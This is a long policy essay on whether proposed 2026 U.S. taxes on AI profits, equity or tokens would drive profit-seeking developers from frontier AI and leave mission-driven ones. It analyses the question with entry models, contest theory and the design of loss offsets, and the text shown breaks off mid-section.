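# Whether taxing AI profits leaves the frontier to ideologically driven private developers

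## The taxes proposed and the motives at issue

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. During 2026, American lawmakers and policy researchers proposed dozens of ways to tax these companies, some of which would tax the profits of whoever wins the race to build the most capable systems. Such a tax would reduce the money a developer earns by winning, but not the influence it gains or the benefit to a cause it believes in. The question is whether the tax would therefore drive out developers who race for money and leave the frontier to those who would race anyway.

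If taxing AI profits left the frontier to ideologically driven private developers, that would be a selection effect, meaning a change in who takes part rather than in how each participant behaves. A tax can have either effect without the other. It might make every developer spend a little less on training without driving any of them out, or it might remove one competitor while the others spend as much as before.

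### Rent, profit and the marginal entrant

A profit tax applies to the revenue left after costs. Part of this profit is needed to attract investors, who will not invest in a developer unless they expect to earn at least as much as they could elsewhere. Economists call the profit above that minimum "rent".

Suppose two developers each need $10 billion to compete, and investors want a return of at least 10%, or $1 billion. The stronger developer expects a profit of $4 billion, of which $3 billion is rent. The weaker one expects $1.2 billion, of which $200 million is rent. If the government taxes profits at 25%, the stronger developer keeps $3 billion, a 30% return, and carries on. The weaker one keeps $900 million, a 9% return, and its investors would do better elsewhere. The weaker developer is a marginal entrant, meaning that racing is only just worthwhile for it and a small loss of return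 makes it leave.

If the weaker developer's owners badly wanted to be the people who build this technology, and would accept a return of 5% to do so, the developer would stay with the same accounts and tax. This example illustrates the selection worry, but it also shows how much depends on the tax's design. If the 25% tax had fallen on rent alone, the weaker developer would have paid $50 million and kept $1.15 billion, and owners who cared only about money would have stayed too.

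### The proposals of 2026

The best-known proposal would tax AI companies' stock rather than their profits. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, which it defines broadly enough to include data centers, chips and advanced robotics as well as the sale of large models. Each company would have to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of all its shares outstanding. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would cut every existing owner's stake in half. Sanders told colleagues that the tax was on the companies' stock, which is worth far more than their profits, as Leddy reported in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’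 payable in equity*.

Under the Senate bill, whenever a taxed company later issued shares, whether to new investors or to its own staff as pay, it would have to issue matching shares to the government. The tax would therefore affect each later round of fundraising too, although Sanders's office somewhat loosely describes it as a one-time tax. Young companies would have 90 days to pay once they crossed the $200 million line, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which also describes rules against moving abroad to avoid the tax. Large firms with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations, so that the public received half of those operations only.

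The shares carry votes, and the government would receive shares of each class in proportion to the number outstanding. A company whose founders hold a special class with extra votes would therefore have to issue that class to the government as well. A seven-member commission, appointed by the president from lists supplied by congressional leaders, would cast the votes and place as many directors on each board as the stake allows. Those directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of the company's financial interests without breaching their legal duties. Half the votes is short of a majority but enough to block decisions. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, its announcement of the bill, that the commission would use its votes to stop decisions that hurt the public.

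The Sanders bill would take control as well as money, which complicates the worry that taxes select for the power-hungry. A founder who wants above all to decide what the technology becomes would lose more under it than a passive investor would, and might be the first to give up. The bill would also be a new kind of tax for the United States. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) notes that Congress has never used its taxing power to take part-ownership of a company.

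The main House proposal, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), would instead tax large AI companies on revenue or on tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced it on August 6. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company would calculate the tax both ways and pay the higher amount, and the money would fund public jobs. The rates would start at 2% of the value of tokens and 3% of revenue while unemployment is at or below 5%, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, and would rise with unemployment. For models that anyone can download and run, the company that deploys the model would pay the tax if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs.

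A developer owes a tax on revenue whether or not it makes a profit. A developer with $10 billion in revenue and $12 billion in costs would owe nothing under a profit tax but $300 million under a 3% revenue tax. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. PRIA's legislation-tracking page on the House bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, lists an exclusion for some research and nonprofit uses. If a developer with a mission could organize itself to fit that exclusion, the bill would favor it over a commercial rival by law, even before any selection by motive.

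Proposals to tax AI profits are much vaguer. Such a tax is usually called a windfall profits tax. It is an extra charge on profits above a level that lawmakers treat as normal, which makes it close to a tax on rent. It is number 23 of Ramzanali's 34 options. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, an August 2026 commentary, the economists Gordon and Patel also list windfall profits, along with computing power and energy, among the tax bases lawmakers are considering. The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, notes that Senator Mark Kelly's plan for an AI Horizon Fund specifies no mechanism but suggests taxing the industry's profits or revenues, among other options. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* may offer the most developed proposal, which is to tax the most profitable companies more heavily everywhere by building on the existing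 international plan for a minimum corporate tax. The paper acknowledges that this needs global coordination.

One reason for the vagueness is that the United States already taxes profits, through a corporate income tax with a headline rate of 21%. The Tax Foundation argues that this tax, together with those on capital gains and property, would probably capture any "supernormal returns" (another term for rent) that AI companies come to make. Ramzanali's figures suggest that the current system collects much less than the headline rate implies. The effective federal rates he cites for four big technology companies range from 7.9% for Alphabet down to 1.4% for Amazon. The two positions are compatible, since a tax can reach large future profits and still collect little from companies that are now deducting enormous investments. The effect of a new AI profit tax on the field would depend on what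 it added to the existing one.

Other proposals tax the resources developers use. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes Senator Ron Wyden's draft of a gross receipts tax on data center operators and a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge larger data centers one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Such taxes make it more expensive to compete at the frontier without reducing the reward for succeeding.

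No federal tax on AI profits, shares or tokens appears to be in force as of early December 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the Senate bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The House bill went to two committees, and PRIA's page, which runs to late August, shows no recorded vote on it. Unless they pass first, both bills lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027. The states have gone further, though not by taxing AI profits specifically. Virginia approved the first statewide tax on the electricity that data centers use, according to *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026). Minnesota ended a sales tax exemption on such electricity in 2025. *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* (Marsden, 2026) describes states collecting far more money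 because of AI, but much of it comes through ordinary taxes on corporate profits and capital gains.

### What developers race for

A developer's money prize, M, is the pre-tax profit it expects if it wins the race. Its non-monetary prize, N, is the value it places on winning apart from money. A developer is profit-seeking if N is zero or small relative to M, and mission-driven if N is large, whether or not its mission is good.

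N can come from a mission, power, ideology or prestige. A mission, in the narrow sense, is a result that the developer wants to see in the world and thinks its own work makes more likely, such as cures for diseases or safe AI. Power is control over the technology and, through it, over the people and governments that come to depend on it. Ideology is a conviction about how society should be arranged, for instance that one country must lead in AI or that no government should restrain AI. Prestige is the credit for being first. Money, for comparison, is the profit that owners, investors and staff with shares hope to divide.

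A developer who wants a disease cured can be content when a rival cures it, but one who wants power or prestige gets neither from a rival's victory. Two developers with an equally large N could therefore behave very differently once one of them falls behind in a race.

Most developers combine these motives. A company's founders, investors and employees may want different things, and whose wishes prevail depends on who controls and funds it. One person can also have several motives, and outsiders have difficulty telling which. When Sanders introduced his bill, he accused the industry's billionaires of seeking to maximize "their power and profit", which names two motives at once. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, while admitting, as Osmonbekov reports, that it was not in his economic interest. That is some evidence of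 a motive besides money, but it is weak, because endorsing a tax costs nothing until a legislature passes it, and a chief executive who expects some tax to come has good commercial reasons to support a mild one.

### Two claims to keep apart

The argument that a profit tax would favor ideologues applies to the AI race a general economic theory about who enters a contest when its money prize shrinks. The critics Leddy quotes on the 2026 proposals raised other objections. Gordon and Patel warned that a tax specifically on AI would slow its adoption and might still raise too little to matter for the national debt. Tax Foundation analysts thought that harsher treatment of data centers could push investment overseas. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the Sanders bill, arguing that a government cannot regulate a company neutrally while owning part of it. The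 Tax Foundation's objection also concerns which developers a policy would favor, but only by country, and a developer's location is weak evidence of its motives.

If a profit tax did change who races, two different things might be true of the developers that remain. They might have stronger motives to race, and so put in more effort or accept more danger to win. Or they might respond less to economic incentives, so that later taxes, fines or lawsuits would influence them less. People who worry about ideologues tend to assert both together.

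The developers who remain after the tax may race harder, or they may care less about money, and either can be true without the other. A founder chasing the largest fortune in history may race as hard as any ideologue, so replacing that founder with an ideologue would leave the pace of the race unchanged but weaken every financial penalty a regulator has. A developer devoted to its cause can also race hard and still fear a large fine, because money spent on fines cannot buy chips. If the remaining developers race harder, the tax has made the race more dangerous, and a government might reasonably want a lower tax or none. If they only care less about money, the tax may do little harm by itself, but governments would need tools that do not work through money, such as licenses, inspections or bans.

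## The case that taxed profits leave the field to ideologues

A developer will enter the race only if it expects to gain at least as much as it spends, counting both money and anything else it hopes to get from winning. Some advocates of taxing AI want to reduce the financial gain. *Reducing profit motivations in AI development*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would tax profits from the use of AI to reduce profit-seeking investment, and explicitly exempts non-profit research. According to the selection argument, such a tax could reduce that investment and still make things worse, because the remaining developers would be those who never needed the profit.

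### Who stays when the money prize shrinks

Let p be a developer's chance of winning, t the tax rate and K the cost of competing. M is the money prize, as before, and N is the non-monetary prize, measured as the sum the developer would accept in its place. The developer races if

p[(1 − t)M + N] ≥ K

The left side is the developer's expected gain after tax, and the right side is what it must spend. K counts in full because a loser has no profit to deduct it from. For simplicity, the rule gives the winner no deduction for K either, which makes the tax harsher than most real ones.

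Suppose four developers have equal chances of winning and each must spend $20 billion to compete. Two are profit-seeking and would make $100 billion by winning. The other two are mission-driven and would make only $40 billion, perhaps because they would turn down some lucrative uses of their models, but they value winning at another $60 billion for non-financial reasons. Without a tax, each developer has a one-in-four chance of a prize it values at $100 billion. That chance is worth $25 billion, more than the $20 billion it must spend, so all four compete.

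A 20% tax cuts the profit-seeking developers' prize to $80 billion. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning it, which is worth $20 billion, exactly the cost of competing. At any higher rate, one of them leaves, though the rule doesn't determine which. The other three then have a one-in-three chance each, which keeps the remaining profit-seeking developer in the race until the tax passes 40%. Above that rate it leaves too, and the two mission-driven developers have even odds. Even if the government took all the profit, each would still have a half chance at something it values at $60 billion. That chance is worth $30 billion, more than the cost of competing, so neither leaves at any tax rate.

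| Tax rate | Who races | Chance of winning, each | Expected gain before costs, profit-seeking ($bn) | Expected gain before costs, mission-driven ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | All four | 25% | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 20% | All four | 25% | 20.0 | 23.0 |
| 30% | One profit-seeking, two mission-driven | 33% | 23.3 | 29.3 |
| 40% | One profit-seeking, two mission-driven | 33% | 20.0 | 28.0 |
| 50% | Two mission-driven | 50% | – | 40.0 |
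| 100% | Two mission-driven | 50% | – | 30.0 |

Each departure raises the remaining developers' chance of winning, which slows further departures. If that chance stayed at one in four, both profit-seeking developers would leave once the tax passed 20%, and both mission-driven developers would leave once it passed 50%. The mission-driven developers stay in at a tax of 60% or 90% partly because their commercial rivals have already left.

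The mission-driven pair are also better off with a 50% tax than with no tax. After paying the $20 billion, each expects a net gain of $20 billion instead of $5 billion. A mission-driven developer could therefore lobby for a profit tax out of self-interest alone.

Real developers have mixed motives, and the rule covers them too. If one of the profit-seeking developers expected $80 billion in profit and valued the prestige of being first at $20 billion, it could tolerate a tax of 25% in a field of four, instead of 20%. As the rate rises, developers drop out roughly in order of how much of their reward is money, starting with those for whom it is the largest share. Those with the strongest other motives leave last or not at all. The condition for staying at every tax rate is that pN is at least K, meaning that the non-monetary prize alone justifies the cost.

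A founder who wants to cure cancer can have as large an N as one who wants to control a government, and both would stay despite the tax. The tax leaves the field to dangerous people only if those with a large N are more dangerous than the people they replace.

### How hard the remaining developers race

In the example above, every developer that races spends $20 billion. Real developers choose how much to spend, and a tax could change that amount as well as the number of competitors. Economists study this choice with all-pay contests, in which everyone pays to compete but only the winner gets the prize. In the simplest kind, the all-pay auction, the biggest spender wins. In *The all-pay auction with complete information*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) worked out every equilibrium of this game, meaning every set of strategies in which no contestant would gain by changing only their own.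 They name research and development races as one of its uses.

If two developers each value winning at $100 billion, neither can settle on a fixed sum, because a rival who guessed it could spend slightly more and win. In equilibrium, each picks a sum at random between zero and $100 billion, with every amount equally likely. Each wins half the time and spends an average of $50 billion, so their combined spending averages $100 billion and neither makes an average gain.

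Now suppose that one of the two is profit-seeking and the other mission-driven, as in the earlier example, and that the government taxes profits at 50%. Winning is now worth $50 billion to the profit-seeking developer and $80 billion to its rival, which would get $20 billion in after-tax profit plus the untaxed $60 billion. The profit-seeking developer will never spend more than $50 billion, so the mission-driven one never needs to spend more than that either.

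In the solution for unequal contestants, which Baye and colleagues credit to earlier work by Arye Hillman and John Riley, the mission-driven developer picks a sum at random between zero and $50 billion, spending $25 billion on average. The profit-seeking developer spends nothing 37.5% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the same range, so it spends about $15.6 billion on average. By spending $50 billion, the mission-driven developer could be sure of winning and come out $30 billion ahead. It will therefore be willing to spend close to nothing only if that also leaves it $30 billion ahead on average. Since winning is worth $80 billion to it, its rival must spend nothing 37.5% of the time.

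The two developers together spend $40.6 billion, compared with $100 billion before the tax. The mission-driven one wins whenever its rival stays out and half the time when its rival competes, or 69% of the time overall. The tax has therefore made a mission-driven winner more likely and the race much less intense. If both developers had been profit-seeking, the same tax would have cut total spending to $50 billion, so $9.4 billion of the reduction comes from the mismatch between them. In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, Hillman and Riley (1989) used the same kind of discouragement in lobbying to explain why few groups actively compete for political favors and why those that do spend so little compared with what the favors are worth.

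With two developers of each kind, most of the calming effect disappears. The two mission-driven developers each value winning at $80 billion, and competition drives their combined spending to $80 billion on average. A profit-seeking developer would have to outspend both of them for a prize worth only $50 billion to it. It spends nothing, because any amount it spent would lose money on average.

| Who competes | Total spending, no tax ($bn) | Total spending, 50% tax ($bn) | Chance that a mission-driven developer wins, 50% tax |
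|---|---|---|---|
| Two profit-seeking | 100 | 50 | – |
| One of each | 100 | 40.6 | 69% |
| One mission-driven, two profit-seeking | 100 | 39.3 to 40.6 | 64% to 69% |
| Two of each | 100 | 80 | 100% |

The row with one mission-driven and two profit-seeking developers gives ranges because that contest has many equilibria. It also shows that an extra commercial rival hardly matters, whereas an extra mission-driven one doubles the spending. Someone who worries mainly about the speed of the race should therefore ask how many developers have a large N, since a single ideologue facing discouraged commercial rivals has little reason to hurry, but two ideologues would race each other.

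The all-pay auction exaggerates how easily a tax drives developers out, because the highest spender always wins, even by one dollar. With two profit-seeking and two ideological developers, a 1% tax would make both profit-seeking developers give up, because the prize would be worth $99 billion to them and $99.6 billion to their rivals. In AI research, luck and talent matter too, and luck weakens the selection effect and strengthens the slowdown. Another standard contest works like a lottery, in which a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. In that contest, with no separate entry cost, the profit-seeking developers would stay until the tax passed 62.5%. At a 50% tax, each of them would still have about an 8% chance of winning, and total spending would have fallen from $75 billion to $46 billion.

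Glazer and Konrad (1999), in *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, consider taxes in both kinds of contest and find conditions under which a tax does not reduce effort. Whether a tax discourages anyone depends mainly on how it treats contestants' spending.

### When nobody leaves

A tax on AI profits could make ideology more important at the frontier even if no developer leaves. If the tax makes money matter less in the decisions of founders, investors and employees, they will make more of those decisions for other reasons, including ideological ones.

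*Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl, 2017) applied this idea to people choosing a profession. Income taxes make high pay less attractive, and so make what the paper terms a "calling" relatively more attractive. Suppose someone could earn $400,000 a year in finance or $200,000 in research, and would enjoy research enough to give up $120,000 a year for it. Without taxes, this person goes into finance. With an income tax above 40%, they choose research. At 50%, for example, finance pays only $100,000 more after tax, which is less than the enjoyment is worth.

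An earlier draft of the paper, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015), sets out the model in detail. Each worker has a level of productivity in, and a non-monetary liking for, every profession, and picks the one where after-tax income plus liking, minus the burden of the hours worked, is highest. This is the entry rule applied to a person instead of a company. The economists fitted the model to 2005 American data on eleven skilled professions, added estimates of how much each profession helps or harms everyone else, and looked for the income tax that would do the most good.

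The best tax had a top rate of 37%, and it moved few people. Compared with having no income tax, it cut finance's share of skilled workers from 5.7% to 5.3% and raised research's share from 5.9% to 6.2%. The whole reform made people better off by 1.2%. Even under the much higher rates of 1980, finance's share was 4.7% and research's was 6.3%. The draft describes this as "only slightly different" from the result with no tax, though finance lost about a sixth of its skilled workers. Research's share rose by only 0.4 percentage points.

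These results suggest that taxes have a modest effect on who does what, though a tax on AI profits could have a larger one. Lockwood and colleagues modelled an income tax that applies to every profession alike, so it gives no one a financial reason to move between two equally paid jobs. A tax on AI profits alone would lower the value of shares in AI companies and leave pay elsewhere unchanged. An engineer motivated by money could move to a hedge fund, while one who believed in building AI would have nowhere else to do it. Policies that single out one profession do have much stronger effects in the model. In one version, the best subsidy for research multiplied researchers' pay several times and drew in 45% of all skilled workers.

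Specialized skill has the opposite effect. When Lockwood and colleagues allowed people to be much better at one profession than at others, the best top tax rate fell from 37% to about 12%, because high earners would have lost too much by switching professions. Leading AI researchers may well be in this position. The economists had not directly measured how readily people change profession when pay changes. They inferred it from the growth of jobs and wages in finance between 1980 and 2005, and in the published abstract they call the evidence on such switching "very uncertain".

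Their paper treats the movement toward callings as a benefit because the lower-paid callings it covers include teaching and medical research. The selection argument relies on the same mechanism, but its proponents worry that the people who pursue AI development as a calling will be ideologues.

Owners and managers face a similar choice whenever one of their goals conflicts with profit. Suppose the founder and owner of an AI company could make $10 million by selling a model to a customer whose politics the founder dislikes, but would give up to $6 million to avoid the sale. Without a tax, the founder makes the sale. With a 50% tax, the founder turns it down, because acting on the same convictions now costs $5 million instead of $10 million.

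Alchian and Kessel (1962), in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, made this argument about companies whose profits the government limits. Regulators allowed American public utilities to earn a return of roughly 6%. If a utility could earn more, its owners could not keep the excess, so they lost nothing by spending it inside the firm. Alchian and Kessel predicted that such firms would have more lavish offices and more congenial staff than competitive firms. They also expected these firms to give more to education, science and charity, and their managers to spend more of their working time on civic causes. They expected this because utility managers paid less to indulge tastes that everyone has, not because utilities attracted people with unusual tastes.

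In a comment printed with the paper, the economist Gary Becker extended the point from profit limits to the ordinary income tax, which also falls on money and not on satisfaction. He also proposed a way to measure the effect. Suppose a monopoly has $100 of capital and could earn $10 a year, in an economy where the normal return is 5%. If regulators let it keep only $5, its owners might take another $3 worth of satisfaction in other forms. A buyer who valued both the money and the satisfaction would pay $160 for the business, since $8 is 5% of $160. The monetary return would be $5 on $160, or about 3%, and the gap between 3% and 5% would show how much of the return the owners were taking in other forms. If a frontier developer sold for far more than its expected profits could justify, an investor might suspect something similar, although optimism about future profits could also explain the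 price.

The paper's one statistical test concerned prejudice, which Alchian and Kessel regarded as a taste that employers pay to indulge. Of 352 Harvard Business School graduates, 36% were Jewish, compared with fewer than 18% of the 74 who worked in fields the paper classed as monopolized. This fits the theory that employers with limited profits indulge their prejudices more. The evidence is weak, because the graduates may have had their own preferences among industries and the paper did not compare the same firms with and without a profit limit.

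A profit cap is in effect a 100% tax on profits above the limit, so an owner who has reached the limit gives up nothing by spending more on a preference. Under a 25% tax, the owner would still give up 75 cents of after-tax profit for each dollar spent. Of the taxes proposed in 2026, a windfall profits tax with a high rate would come closest to a cap, but its effect would depend on the developer having profits to tax. Alchian and Kessel expected a utility that earned less than its limit to behave like any other business and cut its luxuries. Similarly, the tax would not make preferences less expensive for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all of which Ramzanali lists as unprofitable, until they earned enough to owe it.

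Chetty and Saez's *Dividend and Corporate Taxation in an Agency Model of the Firm* (2010) seems to contradict this argument. In their model, managers like to spend company money on pet projects, and shareholders try to stop them. A dividend tax makes the problem worse, because managers can avoid the tax by keeping the cash and spending it on their projects. A corporate profits tax does not add to this temptation. The model draws on the American dividend tax cut of 2003, after which companies quickly paid out more, especially those whose executives or directors owned many shares.

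The difference probably depends on when the tax applies. If a developer funds a pet project from profits that have already been taxed, each dollar spent costs the shareholders a full after-tax dollar, so the profit tax does not make the project cheaper. If the developer can deduct the project as a business expense, or turns down revenue to pursue its mission, the state bears part of the cost. Much of what an ideologically driven developer might do, such as training a model to promote its views or refusing certain customers, would lower taxable profit in one of these ways. A profit tax could therefore encourage such behavior, but governments could weaken the effect by limiting what developers can deduct.

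### What the argument assumes

The entry rule assumes that losers bear the whole cost of competing. If the government refunded part of their losses, a profit tax would discourage far fewer developers. The rule also assumes that mission-driven developers can raise the $20 billion, even though each expects only $10 billion in after-tax profit at a 50% rate.

The example assumes that all four developers have the same chance of winning, which favors the argument. If the profit-seeking developers were slightly better at building AI, each might have a 28% chance of winning, and each mission-driven developer 22%. A profit-seeking developer would then stay until the tax reached about 29%, while one of the two mission-driven developers would leave at about 23%. A profit tax removes the developers closest to giving up, and these are the ones who care most about money only if the developers are otherwise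 similar.

The same point applies to how hard they race. Baye and colleagues note that in an all-pay auction, turning effort into success more efficiently has the same effect as valuing the prize more. With one developer of each kind and a 50% tax, the profit-seeking developer would be level with its rival if it made 1.6 times as much progress per dollar. A commercial developer with the best engineers could therefore lose a large part of its prize to the tax and still be more likely to win.

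Another assumption is that developers are deciding whether to start. The leading ones have already spent heavily on chips, data centers and staff, and they can't recover much of that by leaving. If each of the four developers had already spent $12 billion of its $20 billion, a profit-seeking one would compare its expected gain with the remaining $8 billion and stay until the tax passed 68%. A moderate tax might then drive out no existing developers. It would do more to discourage new ones, and those that entered anyway would be disproportionately mission-driven, so the selection effect could take years to appear.

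The argument also assumes that the tax doesn't affect N. This is plausible for some motives, since a founder who wants credit for being first can get it at any tax rate. But a developer who plans to spend its profits on curing diseases or buying political influence can do less of either after tax. If half of the mission-driven developers' $60 billion depended on after-tax profit, one of them would leave once the tax passed about 86%. They would no longer be immune to the tax, but they would still stay at much higher rates than their commercial rivals would.

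Finally, N may depend on who else is racing. A developer might want to win mainly because it thinks its profit-seeking rivals are careless. If the tax drove those rivals out, winning would matter less to it, and it might slow down or leave. But a developer that feared a rival's ideology more than a rival's carelessness would be willing to spend more than before the tax, because it would think that with fewer commercial developers left, someone with the wrong beliefs was more likely to win.

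## The case that a well-designed profit tax changes nobody's decision to enter

In the example of the four developers, the tax drives out the profit-seeking ones because the government takes part of the winner's prize but leaves each loser to bear its whole $20 billion cost. If the government instead paid the same share of every developer's costs as it took of their income, gains and losses would shrink in equal proportion, and a developer interested only in money would have no reason to change its mind about racing.

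### Sharing costs as well as income

Economists call this a cash-flow tax, or a Brown tax after E. Cary Brown, who described the principle in 1948. The government takes a share t of whatever the developer earns and pays the same share of whatever it spends, in the year it spends it. A profit-seeking developer's expected gain is then

p(1 − t)M − (1 − t)K = (1 − t)(pM − K)

At any rate below 100%, (1 − t) is positive, so the tax can't turn an expected gain into an expected loss, or the reverse. A developer that spends $20 billion for a one-in-four chance of $100 billion expects to gain $5 billion without a tax. With a 50% tax, the government pays $10 billion of the cost and takes $50 billion if the developer wins, which leaves an expected gain of $2.5 billion. If the cost were $30 billion, the developer would expect to lose $5 billion without the tax and $2.5 billion with it, and would stay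 out either way. A tax is called neutral if it leaves every profitable investment profitable and every unprofitable one unprofitable.

Whether a profit tax is neutral depends on loss offset, the extent to which the state shares a developer's losses through refunds or deductions from later profits. *Tax Policy and Entrepreneurial Entry* (2000) states that a proportional tax with full loss offset does not affect the decision to start a business for anyone who judges a venture by its average outcome. Investors who dislike risk might even welcome such a tax, since the government would bear half of any loss.

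Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, apply the idea to AI companies. They write that, in theory, a government can tax only rent by letting companies deduct all investment immediately, but not interest. (The government has already paid its share of the investment, so an interest deduction would count part of the cost twice.) They think rates on true rents could approach 100% without discouraging investment.

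Norway taxes oil companies on roughly this principle, at a combined rate of 78%. According to Norskpetroleum.no's official guide, *The petroleum tax system*, companies pay the ordinary 22% company tax and then a special tax of 71.8% on what remains. Since 2022 they have deducted investments from the special tax immediately, and when a company makes a loss, the state pays it the special tax's share of the loss the following year. The ordinary company tax is less generous, because companies write off investments over six years and carry losses forward.

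Norway had tried refunds earlier, on a smaller scale. From 2005, the state repaid 78% of exploration costs to companies that had no taxable income yet. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Exploration* says this scheme helped attract new and smaller companies, along with two others that let companies check their eligibility in advance and gave them regular access to acreage in mature areas. It names oil prices as the biggest influence on exploration but says the three measures had effects well beyond what prices explain. Since all three were introduced within about five years, it is hard to isolate the refund's effect. Still, a very high profit tax evidently didn't stop newcomers from entering.

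Norwegian oil is a favorable case because the fields can't be moved, whereas AI developers can move their staff and models abroad. Even in mining, some economists doubt that the tax is neutral. *Some economics of mining taxation*, which discusses Australia's attempts to tax mining profits, argues that profit-based taxes weaken the incentive to keep costs down and that a Brown tax reduces the incentive to mine.

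One reason to expect something similar in AI is that some costs never appear in a company's accounts. Suppose that $4 billion of a developer's $20 billion cost is the unpaid effort of its founders and the higher salaries its engineers gave up elsewhere. The government refunds its share of only the other $16 billion. At a 50% tax rate, the developer's expected gain falls from $5 billion to $500 million, and at rates above about 56%, the developer leaves.

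### When only the winners pay

In *"Success Taxes," Entrepreneurial Entry, and Innovation*, Gentry and Hubbard (2005) use "success tax" to mean the extra burden on ventures that do well when the tax system doesn't share losses equally. They studied American households between 1979 and 1993, about 3% of which entered self-employment each year. People were less likely to enter when success would have moved them into a much higher tax bracket. Gentry and Hubbard had earlier estimated that the 1993 rise in top tax rates cut entry by as much as 20% among upper-middle-income households.

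This supports the theory, but most of these people were starting businesses very different from a frontier developer. The results for innovative industries were mixed. People who moved into such industries seemed unaffected by the success tax, though Gentry and Hubbard caution that taxes may have influenced which industry people chose. They leave open whether executives of larger companies respond the same way.

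How much a profit tax discourages entry depends on how much of their losses developers can recover. The table uses the earlier race, in which four developers must each spend $20 billion. This time the winner can deduct its costs, and losers recover some fraction of what the same deduction would save them in tax if they had profits.

| Share of the deduction's value that losers recover | Tax rate above which a profit-seeking developer leaves |
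|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 100% | Never |

American tax law doesn't give companies a refund for their losses. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Net operating loss deduction* section, a company can carry a loss forward to any later year, but can use it to offset only 80% of that year's taxable income. Apart from farms and some insurers, companies can't apply new losses to past profits. If a developer lost $50 billion over several years and then earned $10 billion, it could deduct $8 billion and would owe 21% of the remaining $2 billion, or $420 million, while still $40 billion behind overall. The law also limits the use of past losses after a company changes owners, which makes a failed developer's losses worth less to a buyer.

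The law treats spending more generously. Congress restored the immediate deduction of domestic research costs, which companies had been spreading over five years since 2022 (Cilluffo, Buffie and colleagues, 2025, *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*). They must still spread the cost of research done abroad over 15 years, according to Mondaq. Companies can also deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, which should cover the chips and servers in a data center, but they must write off most commercial buildings over 39 years. Companies can claim a research tax credit on top of these deductions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit*.

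For a company with large profits, these rules are close to neutral and sometimes favor investment. Companies can also deduct interest, up to 30% of earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. Korinek and Lockwood point out that combining early write-offs with interest deductions can turn the tax on a debt-financed investment into a subsidy.

A company without profits gains much less, because the deductions only add to the losses it carries forward. Alphabet can deduct its AI spending from its advertising profits in the same year, which is worth as much as a 21% refund. OpenAI and Anthropic have no profits yet, so they have to wait. A $20 billion deduction is worth $4.2 billion to Alphabet now. It is worth about $2.6 billion to a developer that can't use it for five years and whose investors want a 10% return, and it may be worth nothing to a developer that fails. The current rules therefore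 favor large, diversified companies over independent ones, regardless of their motives. A separate tax on AI profits could remove this advantage by forbidding companies to offset AI losses against other income, but unless it also offered refunds, Alphabet would have to wait for AI profits to use its deductions, just as Anthropic does.

Using tax returns, Cooper and Knittel (2010) estimated in *The Implications of Tax Asymmetry for U.S. Corporations* that the lack of full refunds cut the real value of American companies' losses by about half, with younger firms among the hardest hit. In *Partial Loss Refundability*, Cooper and Knittel (2006) followed corporate losses between 1993 and 2003. Companies used 50–60% of them within ten years, often after a long delay, and never used 25–30%.

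In the table, a profit-seeking developer with a recovery rate of one half stays until the total tax on its profits passes 40%. The existing 21% rate would not drive it out, but adding an AI surcharge of 20 percentage points would. Since the period Cooper and Knittel studied, Congress has abolished the general right to apply losses to the previous two years' profits and added the 80% cap, but has let companies keep new losses indefinitely instead of for 20 years. An independent developer facing years of losses could easily recover less than half.

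A government that didn't want to send checks to loss-making AI companies could let them carry losses forward with interest. *The Neutrality of the Resource Rent Tax* (Garnaut and Clunies Ross, 1979) showed that this is strictly neutral only if the interest rate matches the return investors require from the project. If investors want 15% a year and the government credits 4%, a dollar of deductions carried forward for five years is worth about 60 cents. No tax authority has the information to match the rate to each investment. Interest also doesn't help a company that never earns a profit. Norway's earlier exploration scheme dealt with this by making a refund possible for companies that had chosen to carry losses forward and then left the Norwegian shelf, according to Norskpetroleum.no's *Number and diversity of companies*.

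### What refunds do for mission-driven developers

The neutrality result assumes that money is the only reward. A mission-driven developer also receives N, which the government doesn't tax, so its expected gain under a fully refunding tax is

(1 − t)(pM − K) + pN

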